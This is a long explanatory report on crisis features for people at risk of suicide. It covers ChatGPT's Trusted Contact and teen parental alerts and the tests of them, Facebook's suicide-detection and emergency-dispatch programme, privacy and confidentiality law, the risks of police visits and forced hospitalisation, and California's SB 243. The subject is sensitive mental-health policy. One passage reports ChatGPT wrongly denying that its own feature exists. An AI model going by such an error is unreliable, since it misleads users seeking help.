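Trusted Contact can help only people who know it exists. NPR reporter Rhitu Chatterjee, a ChatGPT user, had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a colleague opened a new account, and the set-up process did not mention the feature. When the colleague asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app and corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

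OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode. It also said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is late to begin the set-up, because ChatGPT can't alert the contact until they have accepted. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the set-up and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

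That would be easy to do. A new user could see the option during set-up, next to the choice of voice, and skip it with one click.

### Tests in which no parent heard anything

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a mode for users it knows or believes to be under 18. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), published in October, testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, they talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and received no parental alerts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes conversations of 15 minutes, half an hour and an hour, all without an alert.

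Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who states a plan on their first evening using ChatGPT would be the least likely to trigger an alert.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the result as a count of prompts. This does not imply a detection rate of 0.4%, because a tester may send many prompts in one conversation, for which one alert would be enough. The result for the new accounts is more informative.

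OpenAI disputes the findings. It says linked accounts take several hours to become fully active, and that much of the testing took place before then (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026). Tom Siegel, who led the tests, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts (NPR, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

Both explanations fit the accounts that did produce alerts, because an account with weeks of history has probably also had weeks to finish linking. The accounts Siegel mentions are therefore the best evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but there are only "several" of them. A better test would be to link some accounts, use them only for homework for a week, and then begin the crisis conversations.

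Even that test couldn't show whether the process fails because the software doesn't flag the conversation, the reviewers dismiss it, or the message doesn't reach the parent. Reviewers might also recognise a scripted teenager on an empty account as a test, though there is no evidence that this happened. OpenAI could check its records for the test accounts and publish what it finds.

OpenAI's current help page warns that alerts may take up to a few hours to start working after a parent links the accounts. An earlier version, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not mention a delay. The delay could be a problem for a parent who links the accounts because they are worried about their child that night.

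Alerts also depend on the account's age setting. Common Sense Media registered some test accounts as adults and then repeatedly told ChatGPT that the user was 13, but over many days none switched to teen mode. OpenAI says it deliberately uses several signals to estimate age, which can take up to two weeks. Until then, it adds some protections, but they are weaker than those in teen mode.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who trust the announcements will believe the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble". This belief is dangerous if the alerts are unreliable. A parent receives no alert when the system misses a crisis, just as when nothing is wrong, and a parent who relies on the system may ask fewer questions.

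### No figures on alerts

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the same day as the tests. Teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it, and less than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or stopped within five minutes. That is far better than the gambling pop-ups achieved, but some of these teenagers would have stopped anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

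These figures don't show how well the alerts work. In August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. There seem to be no public answers as of December 2026. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI told NPR only that it had seen "good adoption".

OpenAI presumably knows how many people have signed up, how many alerts it has sent and how long each review took. Errors are harder to count, because a reviewer who sends an alert may never learn what the contact found. OpenAI could send the contact a short follow-up message asking whether the person had needed help. Finding missed cases would require a different check, such as having clinicians read a random sample of unflagged conversations from users who had agreed to it, as in the Ash audit.

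### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was the 29-year-old woman who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington until 2024. That autumn she told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She died by suicide in February 2025, more than a year before Trusted Contact existed.

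Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told NPR that months later Rottenberg's best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted it. Her parents decided not to sue OpenAI.

Someone could understandably want the company to have told a person close to Rottenberg. Her parents were already worried, and she had a friend who knew her well. They could have visited, called her therapist or stayed with her, and they lacked only the information that ChatGPT had. Showing her a phone number left it to her to pass that information on.

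But she may have written so freely to ChatGPT because it would not tell anyone. She kept her suicidal thoughts from a therapist, who might have acted on them, and from the people who would have been most upset. If she had expected ChatGPT to contact her mother, she might have told no one. Her family would then not have had the record that later helped them understand what had happened.

How much would have been lost if she had stopped writing? Suppose that confiding in a chatbot has a value c for a person in crisis, that a possible alert adds a further benefit a, and that a share d of these people stop confiding because of it. Alerts then do more good than harm overall if

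(1 − d) × a > d × c

If a fifth of people stopped confiding, the alert would need to do at least a quarter as much good as the conversation, and if half stopped, at least as much good.

None of these values is known, and people disagree most about c. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to others. If she is right, c was negative, and scaring her daughter away from ChatGPT might have helped. For someone with no friends and a long wait for treatment, c could be large. Rottenberg's case can't show which situation is more common, because people whom a chatbot helped through a bad night rarely make the news.

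Trusted Contact largely avoids the problem by being optional, since people who don't want an alert can keep writing as before. But for the same reason, it might have done nothing for Rottenberg. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact when a chatbot suggests it. Rottenberg might have named her friend if ChatGPT had asked her while she was travelling in the summer of 2024.

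### Agreeing in advance and refusing in the moment

A person who names a contact is deciding for their future self. Psychiatrists call the strongest form of this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast. A patient, while well, asks others to overrule what they may say in a later crisis.

Trusted Contact is much weaker than that because the user can remove the contact in settings at any time, and OpenAI describes no exception during a review. A user who reads the warning and panics can apparently delete the contact before the reviewers decide. OpenAI could close this gap by delaying removals by a day, if users agreed to that when they signed up. But the delay would also apply to someone who had just left a violent partner and needed to remove that partner immediately. Given this risk, it seems right to let people remove a contact at once, even though some will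 do so to avoid being found.

The warning involves a similar trade-off. It gives users the chance to call their contact themselves, much as 988 counsellors seek a person's cooperation before acting without it. But it also gives notice to someone who does not want to be stopped. OpenAI chose to warn users, and its help page says that without a warning, no reviewer will see the conversation for this purpose and the contact won't be notified. People are more likely to keep writing if they can rely on that.

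Whiteside's organisation held focus groups with members of its support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt. Participants wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people with more severe problems were less keen on having an AI escalate a crisis. The focus group participants, however, already turned to others for help and were describing a contact they had picked themselves. Advance consent probably suits them better than it suits people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

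### What the contact takes on

A trusted contact agrees to receive an alert that may come at any hour, or never. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* assures contacts that they are not counsellors and are not responsible for keeping the person safe. It recommends asking plainly about suicide, avoiding guilt or judgement, and arranging a time to check in again. This is good advice and close to what the QPR course teaches, but reading a web page after an alarming text message does not replace taking the course.

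If the user doesn't answer, OpenAI suggests that the contact try another way to reach them, then ask somebody else to check on them, and call emergency services if there may be immediate danger. The contact has to judge that danger without having seen the conversation. A frightened contact in another city may well call the police, so officers could arrive at the home of a user who had agreed only to have a friend messaged.

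Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy but gives the contact less information. As a compromise, users could decide in advance whether an alert may also state how urgent the reviewers think the situation is. The contact would then know whether to call in the morning or go to the user immediately. A wrong estimate could do harm, though, and OpenAI may not want to be responsible for it.

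Some contacts will see the message too late. If the user has died by then, telling the contact that they were not responsible may be little comfort. Declining the role is also difficult, because a friend may fear that refusing will hurt the user. OpenAI recommends that users talk to the friend before sending the invitation, which at least gives the friend a chance to explain. Each user can name only one contact. A second would spread the burden and make it more likely that someone is awake when an alert arrives.

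### Unsafe homes and teenagers' privacy

Adults can avoid naming someone who frightens them if they are free to choose, but a controlling partner could insist on being the contact. A user can also lose trust in an old friend they named. An occasional reminder to check who is listed would help in that case, but would do little for someone whose partner controls the choice.

Teenagers have less choice because they can't use Trusted Contact and can link to only one parent or guardian. A 15-year-old who is afraid of their father can decline the link, but then no one receives an alert. If the accounts are already linked, the father will know something is going on when the teenager unlinks them. The alert doesn't reveal what the teenager wrote, but an angry parent can demand the phone to read it.

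US health-privacy rules allow clinicians to stop treating a parent as the child's representative if they reasonably believe the parent abuses or endangers the child. In California, minors aged 12 and over can consent to counselling themselves, and the therapist is supposed to involve a parent unless the therapist thinks, after talking to the minor, that this would be inappropriate. OpenAI's help page describes no exception to parental notifications for a teenager who writes that the parent is the reason they want to die. The reviewers may handle such cases sensibly, but parents and teenagers can't find out how.

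OpenAI could let a teenager and parent agree on a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, who would receive the alert if the reviewers saw signs of danger at home. This would not help if the parent refused, and the company would also have to make sure the second adult was safe.

Even in a good home, teenagers have reason to want some privacy. They may accept an alert about suicide but object to one about eating, and every new trigger gives them another subject to avoid with ChatGPT. Parents have a strong claim to know when their child is in danger, but a much weaker one when the child is merely unhappy. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to keep the list of triggers short and explain it plainly to teenagers when they link their accounts.

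### Who reads the chats, and what the law protects

An alert requires strangers to read what may be the most intimate thing a user has written. OpenAI describes the reviewers as specially trained but does not say what the training involves, how many reviewers there are or which languages they read. Many users would also want to know where the reviewers are and who employs them. On its help page, OpenAI promises to keep the contact's details only as long as needed, with exceptions for legal, security and abuse-prevention reasons. The page gives no such limit for the flagged conversation or the reviewers' decision.

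OpenAI can also use conversations to improve its models. The current help page on parental controls lists the setting that allows this as on by default for linked teenagers, though parents can turn it off. The earlier version listed it as off by default. Given the criticism of Crisis Text Line in 2022, OpenAI would be wise to exclude any conversation that led to an alert, whatever the setting.

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), usually does not protect what people tell a general chatbot, although many people assume it does. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information. It covers most doctors, hospitals and therapists, health insurers, and companies that handle patient data for them. A company that offers a general chatbot to the public is usually none of these. HIPAA therefore protects a sentence about suicide in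 a therapist's notes but not in ChatGPT, even if the patient pastes it from those notes.

Other laws offer some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million over charges that it had shared users' health data with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that HIPAA does not, and lets consumers sue. But these laws would mostly help after something had gone wrong, and they don't specify when a company may tell a user's relative that the user is suicidal.

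In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that generally keeps what patients tell their psychotherapists out of federal court cases. Chats with an AI assistant have no established equivalent privilege and can become evidence, as the lawsuits against OpenAI show.

### When clinicians break confidentiality

Therapists may also break confidentiality without a patient's consent to prevent harm. HIPAA permits clinicians to give others, including a relative who could help, the information necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to disclose confidential information to protect a patient from harm.

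Therapists' duty to warn mostly concerns danger to other people. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them their daughter was at risk of suicide, and a California appeals court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to such cases. Therapists must still take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, but that may mean more frequent appointments, a safety plan or a hospital stay instead of a call to the family. The rules differ between states.

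For most adults, OpenAI is less likely than a therapist to alert their family to a crisis, because it contacts only someone the user has chosen, while a therapist may call a relative the patient never named. But ChatGPT users don't have the legal protections of therapy, and OpenAI keeps a record of what they wrote.

OpenAI should not close this gap by giving its reviewers the discretion a therapist has. A therapist has met the patient, can ask another question before deciding, and can lose their licence over a bad decision, while a reviewer has a transcript and perhaps a few minutes. Therapists are also supposed to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of treatment, so patients know what a disclosure may lead to. Trusted Contact gives similar notice to people who sign up, which is a good reason to keep it voluntary for adults and to offer it to all of them.

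Therapists are allowed to break confidentiality, but that did not help Rottenberg because her therapist didn't know there was anything to report. A relative may also be out of reach when the danger is greatest. In its launch post on parental notifications, OpenAI wrote that it was still working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached.

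## Sending emergency services: Facebook's suicide detection programme

If a user may die within the hour and nobody close to them can help, a company can still send emergency services. Facebook has done this on a large scale since 2017. Its software searches posts and live videos for signs that someone may be suicidal. Staff review what it flags and, in serious cases, contact the police or other responders near the user.

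### How the software finds a post

Facebook had long relied on users to report a friend's worrying posts. But many posts went unreported or were reported too late, so in 2017 the company also began using machine learning to find them. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) describes the early versions of this system.

The engineers first tried a list of keywords, which also caught people joking about their homework. They then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported, together with the reviewers' decisions. It splits a post into short chunks of text and gives each chunk a weight. The weight is positive if the chunk appears mostly in posts that reviewers considered suicidal, and negative if it appears mostly in others. In simplified form, the post's score is:

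score = Σ wⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the number of times chunk j appears in the post, and wⱼ is its weight. A second classifier scored the comments under the post in the same way. Another model then combined the two scores with details such as the hour and the day of the week, and if the result was high enough, the post went to a reviewer. Facebook later added neural networks, which can recognise that different words have similar meanings.

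*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that the early software flagged too many harmless posts for reviewers to handle. The engineers solved this by using posts that users had reported and reviewers had dismissed as the harmless examples for training the classifier. Most Facebook posts have nothing to do with suicide, so they teach a classifier little about difficult cases. A chatbot company could do the same with the flagged sessions its own reviewers dismiss, such as the 231 in which psychologists found no risk during the September Ash audit.

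Comments from friends helped to show how urgent a post was. Posts by people in imminent danger tended to get comments like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts got comments like "I'm here for you". An AI company doesn't have this signal, because nobody else can see a private chat. But it may have hours of the user's own writing, whereas Facebook may have only a few lines.

The classifier learned from reviewers' decisions, not from what later happened to the people who posted, so it estimates whether a reviewer would consider a post suicidal. If reviewers often overlooked a certain kind of post, the classifier would learn to miss it too.

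### From a flag to a police visit

A trained reviewer reads each post that the software or another user has flagged. The reviewer can dismiss it, show the author helplines and a prompt to contact a friend, or escalate it so that Facebook can call local authorities. *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, says that Meta contacts emergency services when these reviewers are concerned about immediate harm.

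Software also decides which reports reviewers see first. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, wrote that reports marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Some of that difference probably isn't due to the ranking, since reviewers would deal faster with an obvious emergency anyway. For live videos, a tool shows reviewers when comments and reports from viewers increased, so they can find the worrying part quickly. Another tool helps them find contact details for the right local responders.

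Meta advises against cutting off a livestream in which someone says they intend to attempt suicide, because viewers may still be able to help. There is a similar argument for keeping an AI chat open during a crisis, except that no friend is watching the chat who could step in.

The company has published these figures:

| Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About a month in autumn 2017 | Over 100 | Wellness checks after the software flagged a post |
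| From 2017 to September 2018 | Over 1,000 | The same |
| From 2017 to early 2019 | About 3,500 | Flagged cases in which Facebook contacted local responders |
| 2025 | Over 19,000 | Referrals to emergency services from Facebook and Instagram |

The 2025 figure comes from Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), so the programme still runs. That figure may include posts that only users had reported, so the table can't show exactly how much the software's share has grown. The software was already important by 2020. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) reports that the software detected over 80% of the American accounts that the company escalated to local organisations and emergency services between August and October.

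Meta's 19,000 referrals a year amount to about 365 a week. In October 2025, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI sent emergency services to 2% of them, the share of 988 calls that end in dispatch, it would request 24,000 visits a week, more than Meta requested in all of 2025. The right share might be much lower or higher, but a company that copied Facebook's procedure for a popular chatbot could need a far larger review team.

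Meta intends to extend the programme to its chatbot, Meta AI. In July 2026 it was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenager appears to be at imminent risk in a conversation. It does not seem to have launched this by early December.

### Two visits and no outcome data

Natasha Singer of The New York Times obtained police reports on several of Facebook's calls. In one case, an Ohio woman had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. When the police found her, she denied having suicidal thoughts, but an officer made her go to hospital for an evaluation (summarised in Advisory Board, 2019).

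This case isn't clearly a false positive, though critics cite it as an example of what can go wrong. The woman had said that she intended to kill herself and when, and someone who wants the police to leave has good reason to deny being suicidal. Facebook's reviewer could hardly have ignored the post. The officer also had her denial, and had to decide which to believe.

In another case, a man in Rock Hill, South Carolina, was attempting suicide on a livestream. Other people had called the police but couldn't tell them where he was. Facebook gave the police his phone's coordinates, and they found him and took him to hospital.

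Two cases are not enough to show which is more typical. Facebook has reported how many calls it made, but not how many people responders found in danger, how many went to hospital against their will or how many were alive a year later. The psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett wrote in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in February 2019 that little was known about the outcomes of the roughly 3,500 calls or the qualifications of the reviewers, according to The London Economic. They argued that the programme should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent, CBS News reported.

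Informed consent would be difficult to get during a crisis, but the company could ask for it when people open an account. Outside review is easier to arrange, because independent researchers could examine last year's calls without delaying the response to new ones.

Facebook published an account of its reasoning in *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), which discusses the competing values in the design of the tools and how the company balanced them. Facebook also committed to keeping people involved in the decisions. It was less open about how the software worked. Antigone Davis, who led its safety policy, told NPR that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system" (MPR News, *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, 2018). That is a reason to keep the exact signals secret, but not to withhold information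 about outcomes.

The legal scholar Mason Marks went further than Torous and Barnett. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), Marks warned of unnecessary confinement, violent encounters with the police and a higher risk of suicide. Marks also told NPR that users who fear a police visit might stop talking openly. In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Marks concluded that the risks were high and the benefits unclear, and that Facebook should do less of this monitoring.

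Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, called the demand to regulate the algorithm like medicine misguided and alarmist. Toomey also pointed out that some of Marks's proposals are really about how society treats people who may be suicidal. A police officer can mistreat someone whether the call came from Facebook or a neighbour. But a company that makes thousands of calls a year knows what response they are likely to trigger, and shares some responsibility for it.

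Meta could collect much of the missing data by asking responders after each visit whether they found the person and whether the person was in danger. The 988 Lifeline's centres already have to check the first. National statistics are unlikely to show whether the programme works. If one in fifty of the referrals in 2025 prevented a death, the programme would have saved about 380 lives, which is a lot for one programme but only about 0.05% of the more than 700,000 suicide deaths worldwide each year.

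### Why Facebook left out the European Union

Facebook excluded the EU when it expanded the programme abroad in November 2017. In early 2019 it approached the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, about offering the full version there. According to The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021), the commission questioned the plan's lawful basis and its safeguards for sensitive data, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first. Newstalk reports that Facebook had not yet done so.

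In November 2020, Facebook introduced a limited version in the EU. The software could stop recommending posts, or delete those it classified with high confidence as breaking the rules, but it could not send posts to a reviewer. Friends could still report posts. This version protected other users from upsetting content but did little for the person who wrote it.

Meta extended the full programme to Britain, which had left the EU, in April 2022 after talks with the country's health department and data-protection regulator. The EU was still excluded. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page now says only that the company can use the technology to get people help "in many countries".

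The main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It treats information about physical or mental health as a "special category". A company can use such data only if it has an ordinary legal basis and also qualifies for one of a short list of exceptions.

A guess about someone's health can also count as health data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that special protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer will only probably take the medicine. A score that marks a user as probably suicidal is therefore very likely health data, even if the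 user is not suicidal.

One exception covers processing that is necessary to protect a person's "vital interests", meaning their life. For health data, it applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. The standard example is an unconscious patient. A person who is writing about suicide can usually respond to a request for consent. Severe psychosis might make them legally incapable of consenting, but a company can hardly judge that from a few posts.

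The exception fits the last step well, such as calling an ambulance for somebody who has lost consciousness on a livestream. Even a generous reading might not cover searching everyone's posts to find that person, because nearly all of those users are in no danger. This is a problem for Facebook because its programme depends on the search.

Two other exceptions seem more promising. One is explicit consent, which a company could request when a user sets up an account or names an emergency contact. People who refused would get no protection from the search, and they might include some of those at greatest risk. The other is a national law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Britain's Data Protection Act has such a provision for protecting people at risk when asking for their consent would undermine the protection. This may help explain why Britain got the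 full programme first, though Mosseri did not name the legal basis.

An AI company that wants to scan European users' chats for suicidal intent faces the same questions. Users tell a chatbot about their health more directly than they do on Facebook, but a user who writes to an assistant for support has not given explicit consent for staff to read the message and call the police.

### What the police may do

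In much of the United States, armed police officers carry out wellness checks. There seems to be no national count of how many checks end in injury or death. Ward and colleagues (2024) studied police shootings from 2015 to 2020 and estimated that these shootings injured 1,769 people a year, 55% of them fatally. Shootings during wellness checks were among the most likely to be fatal. The study can't show how likely a check is to end in a shooting, but such shootings must be rare given the number of checks.

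*Case v. Montana*, which the US Supreme Court decided in January 2026, shows how a police visit can go wrong. A woman called the police because her former boyfriend was threatening to kill himself. Officers entered his home without a warrant, and one of them shot and wounded him. The court ruled unanimously that the entry was lawful because the police need only an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. A company that passed on a user's statement of suicidal intent would often give them that basis, so Marks's warning about warrantless searches is realistic.

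A visit can also lead to hospitalisation. All American states allow involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation of people who are a danger to themselves or others, and it happens about 1.2 million times a year, according to *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. People hospitalised against their will are usually much more unwell than people who are not, so simply comparing the two groups would make hospitalisation look harmful even if it helped.

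*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone there asks for a person to be hospitalised against their will, a doctor examines the person and decides. Some doctors hospitalise more people than others, and which doctor is on duty is largely a matter of chance, so two similar people may get different decisions.

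A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that strict doctors hospitalise 80% of the people they see and lenient doctors 60%. If both see similar people, only 20% are borderline cases, whose treatment depends on the doctor. Suppose also that 1.2% of the strict doctors' patients die within three months, and 1.0% of the lenient doctors' patients. The researchers attribute the whole difference to the borderline cases:

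effect of hospitalisation = (1.2% − 1.0%) / (80% − 60%) = 1 percentage point

Emanuel and colleagues found that hospitalisation roughly doubled the risk that people in borderline cases would die by suicide or overdose in the following three months. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* reports that it also nearly doubled their risk of being charged with a violent crime. The researchers also found signs that a stay disrupted people's housing and earnings, which might explain part of the harm.

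deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, doubts two assumptions behind this result. One is that chance really determines which doctor a person sees. If a hospital steers its hardest cases to certain doctors, their patients would die more often whatever the doctors decided. The other is that a doctor affects the outcome only by deciding on hospitalisation. If strict doctors also tend to be colder or to prescribe differently, the method would wrongly blame the hospital stay for the effects. Researchers can check whether doctors' patients look alike in the records, but they can't observe every difference between the doctors.

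The estimates come from a single county and do not apply to people whom every doctor would hospitalise. Everyone in the study had already reached an evaluation, so it can't show whether they would have been better off if nobody had come for them. The result is still worrying for an AI company because a reviewer with only a transcript would often send help in borderline cases. The decision rule for acting on a flag includes only the harm from false alarms. If a forced hospital stay also harms some people who really are suicidal, dispatch has a smaller benefit, and the company should require stronger evidence before requesting it.

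There is also a strong case for sending emergency services when an attempt has begun or is about to begin. A safety plan is of little use to someone who is losing consciousness, and a trusted contact may live hours away. People who survive an attempt usually do not go on to die by suicide. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed 90 studies of people who had come to hospital after harming themselves. Between 0.5% and 2% had died by suicide after a year, and somewhat more than 5% after nine years or longer. These rates are far higher than in the general population.

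An AI company that adopted dispatch should therefore limit it to these emergencies. Like the 988 Lifeline, it should try less invasive steps first, and it should ask for a mobile crisis team instead of the police where one can arrive in time.

### When OpenAI contacts the police

OpenAI has so far decided against sending emergency services. In August 2025, it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement because ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private, but that it might refer cases where reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

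OpenAI considered a different rule for users under 18. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025), Sam Altman wrote that if such a user had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. When OpenAI launched parental notifications later that month, it was still working out when to contact the authorities.

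OpenAI published its most detailed rules in April 2026, in *Our commitment to community safety*. The company informs the police if it sees a credible threat that a user will soon harm someone else. The user need not have named a target, a means and a time. For self-harm, the post describes crisis resources, notifications to parents and the trusted contact feature then in preparation. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help, leaving the user to contact emergency services.

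As of December 2026, OpenAI's published rules provide for police referrals when a user is a danger to others, but not when a user is at risk of suicide. Nothing it has published suggests that it has dropped its 2025 position for adults. For teenagers whose parents it can't reach, it has announced an intention but no clear procedure, so a family can't tell whether emergency services would come.

Treating suicide and violence differently has some justification. A potential victim has no control over the conversation, while a suicidal user may have confided in ChatGPT because it would not call the police. But the two dangers can overlap. Someone may plan to kill a relative and then themselves, and a person in psychosis may threaten a neighbour they believe is persecuting them. In such cases, OpenAI's rule on violence could lead it to send the police to someone in acute crisis.

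On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter, or about 15 a week. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or a figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI claimed the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as examples.

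One of these concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable because the replies could show whether the chatbot had encouraged him or both were writing fiction.

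The referral passed through two governments' agencies before it reached the local police. This may be fast enough for a plan discussed over two months, but it would be a poor way to reach someone who intends to die that night. In August 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether OpenAI would alert police in the place where the user lives or where the company is based. Only local responders could help a suicidal user, so OpenAI would need the user's location and a directory of emergency services like the one Facebook's reviewers have.

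OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when the user shows signs of fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, the company may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This could stop a chatbot from feeding an obsession, but it could also cut off people who need help. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, which horrify them, and they keep returning to the subject for reassurance. A classifier could easily mistake that for a fixation on violence.

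OpenAI could reduce this risk by having ChatGPT ask about the thoughts and offer a referral before it closes the chat. It should also exempt users who may be suicidal. Anthropic, which lets Claude end abusive conversations, makes this exception. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to reporting how many chats it ends or what happens after its referrals.

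## Legal duties to have and publish a crisis protocol: California's SB 243

Most of what companies do for users in crisis is voluntary. But SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer them to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to publish it.

### Which chatbots the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, adapts them to the user and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can't discuss mental health or anything else outside the game, and simple voice assistants in speakers.

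Character.AI clearly fits the definition, but it is less certain that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do. An analysis written for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, which their makers market as companions. This suggests that legislators mainly had companion apps in mind. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, whatever its maker calls it, and few people would claim that ChatGPT is used *only* for work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies with general-purpose products may face continuing uncertainty. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably covers some of these products.

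The strongest sign that they are right is a second California law, signed in September 2026, which uses the same definition. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT, so it would be odd if the law didn't cover ChatGPT. No court seems to have ruled on the question yet.

The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in California. A start-up that builds a companion app on Claude therefore needs its own protocol and can't rely on Anthropic's.

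### The protocol and the referral

An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". These requirements apply whether the user is an adult or a child.

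The law's wording about content is clumsy. Legislators presumably wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but "suicidal ideation content" could also describe a chatbot's question about whether the user is thinking of killing themselves. The section on annual reports is broader and requires protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A company that took this literally would forbid its chatbot to ask about suicidal thoughts, which 988 counsellors must do in every conversation. A court probably would not read it that way, since the law also requires a referral, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to end conversations about suicide quickly.

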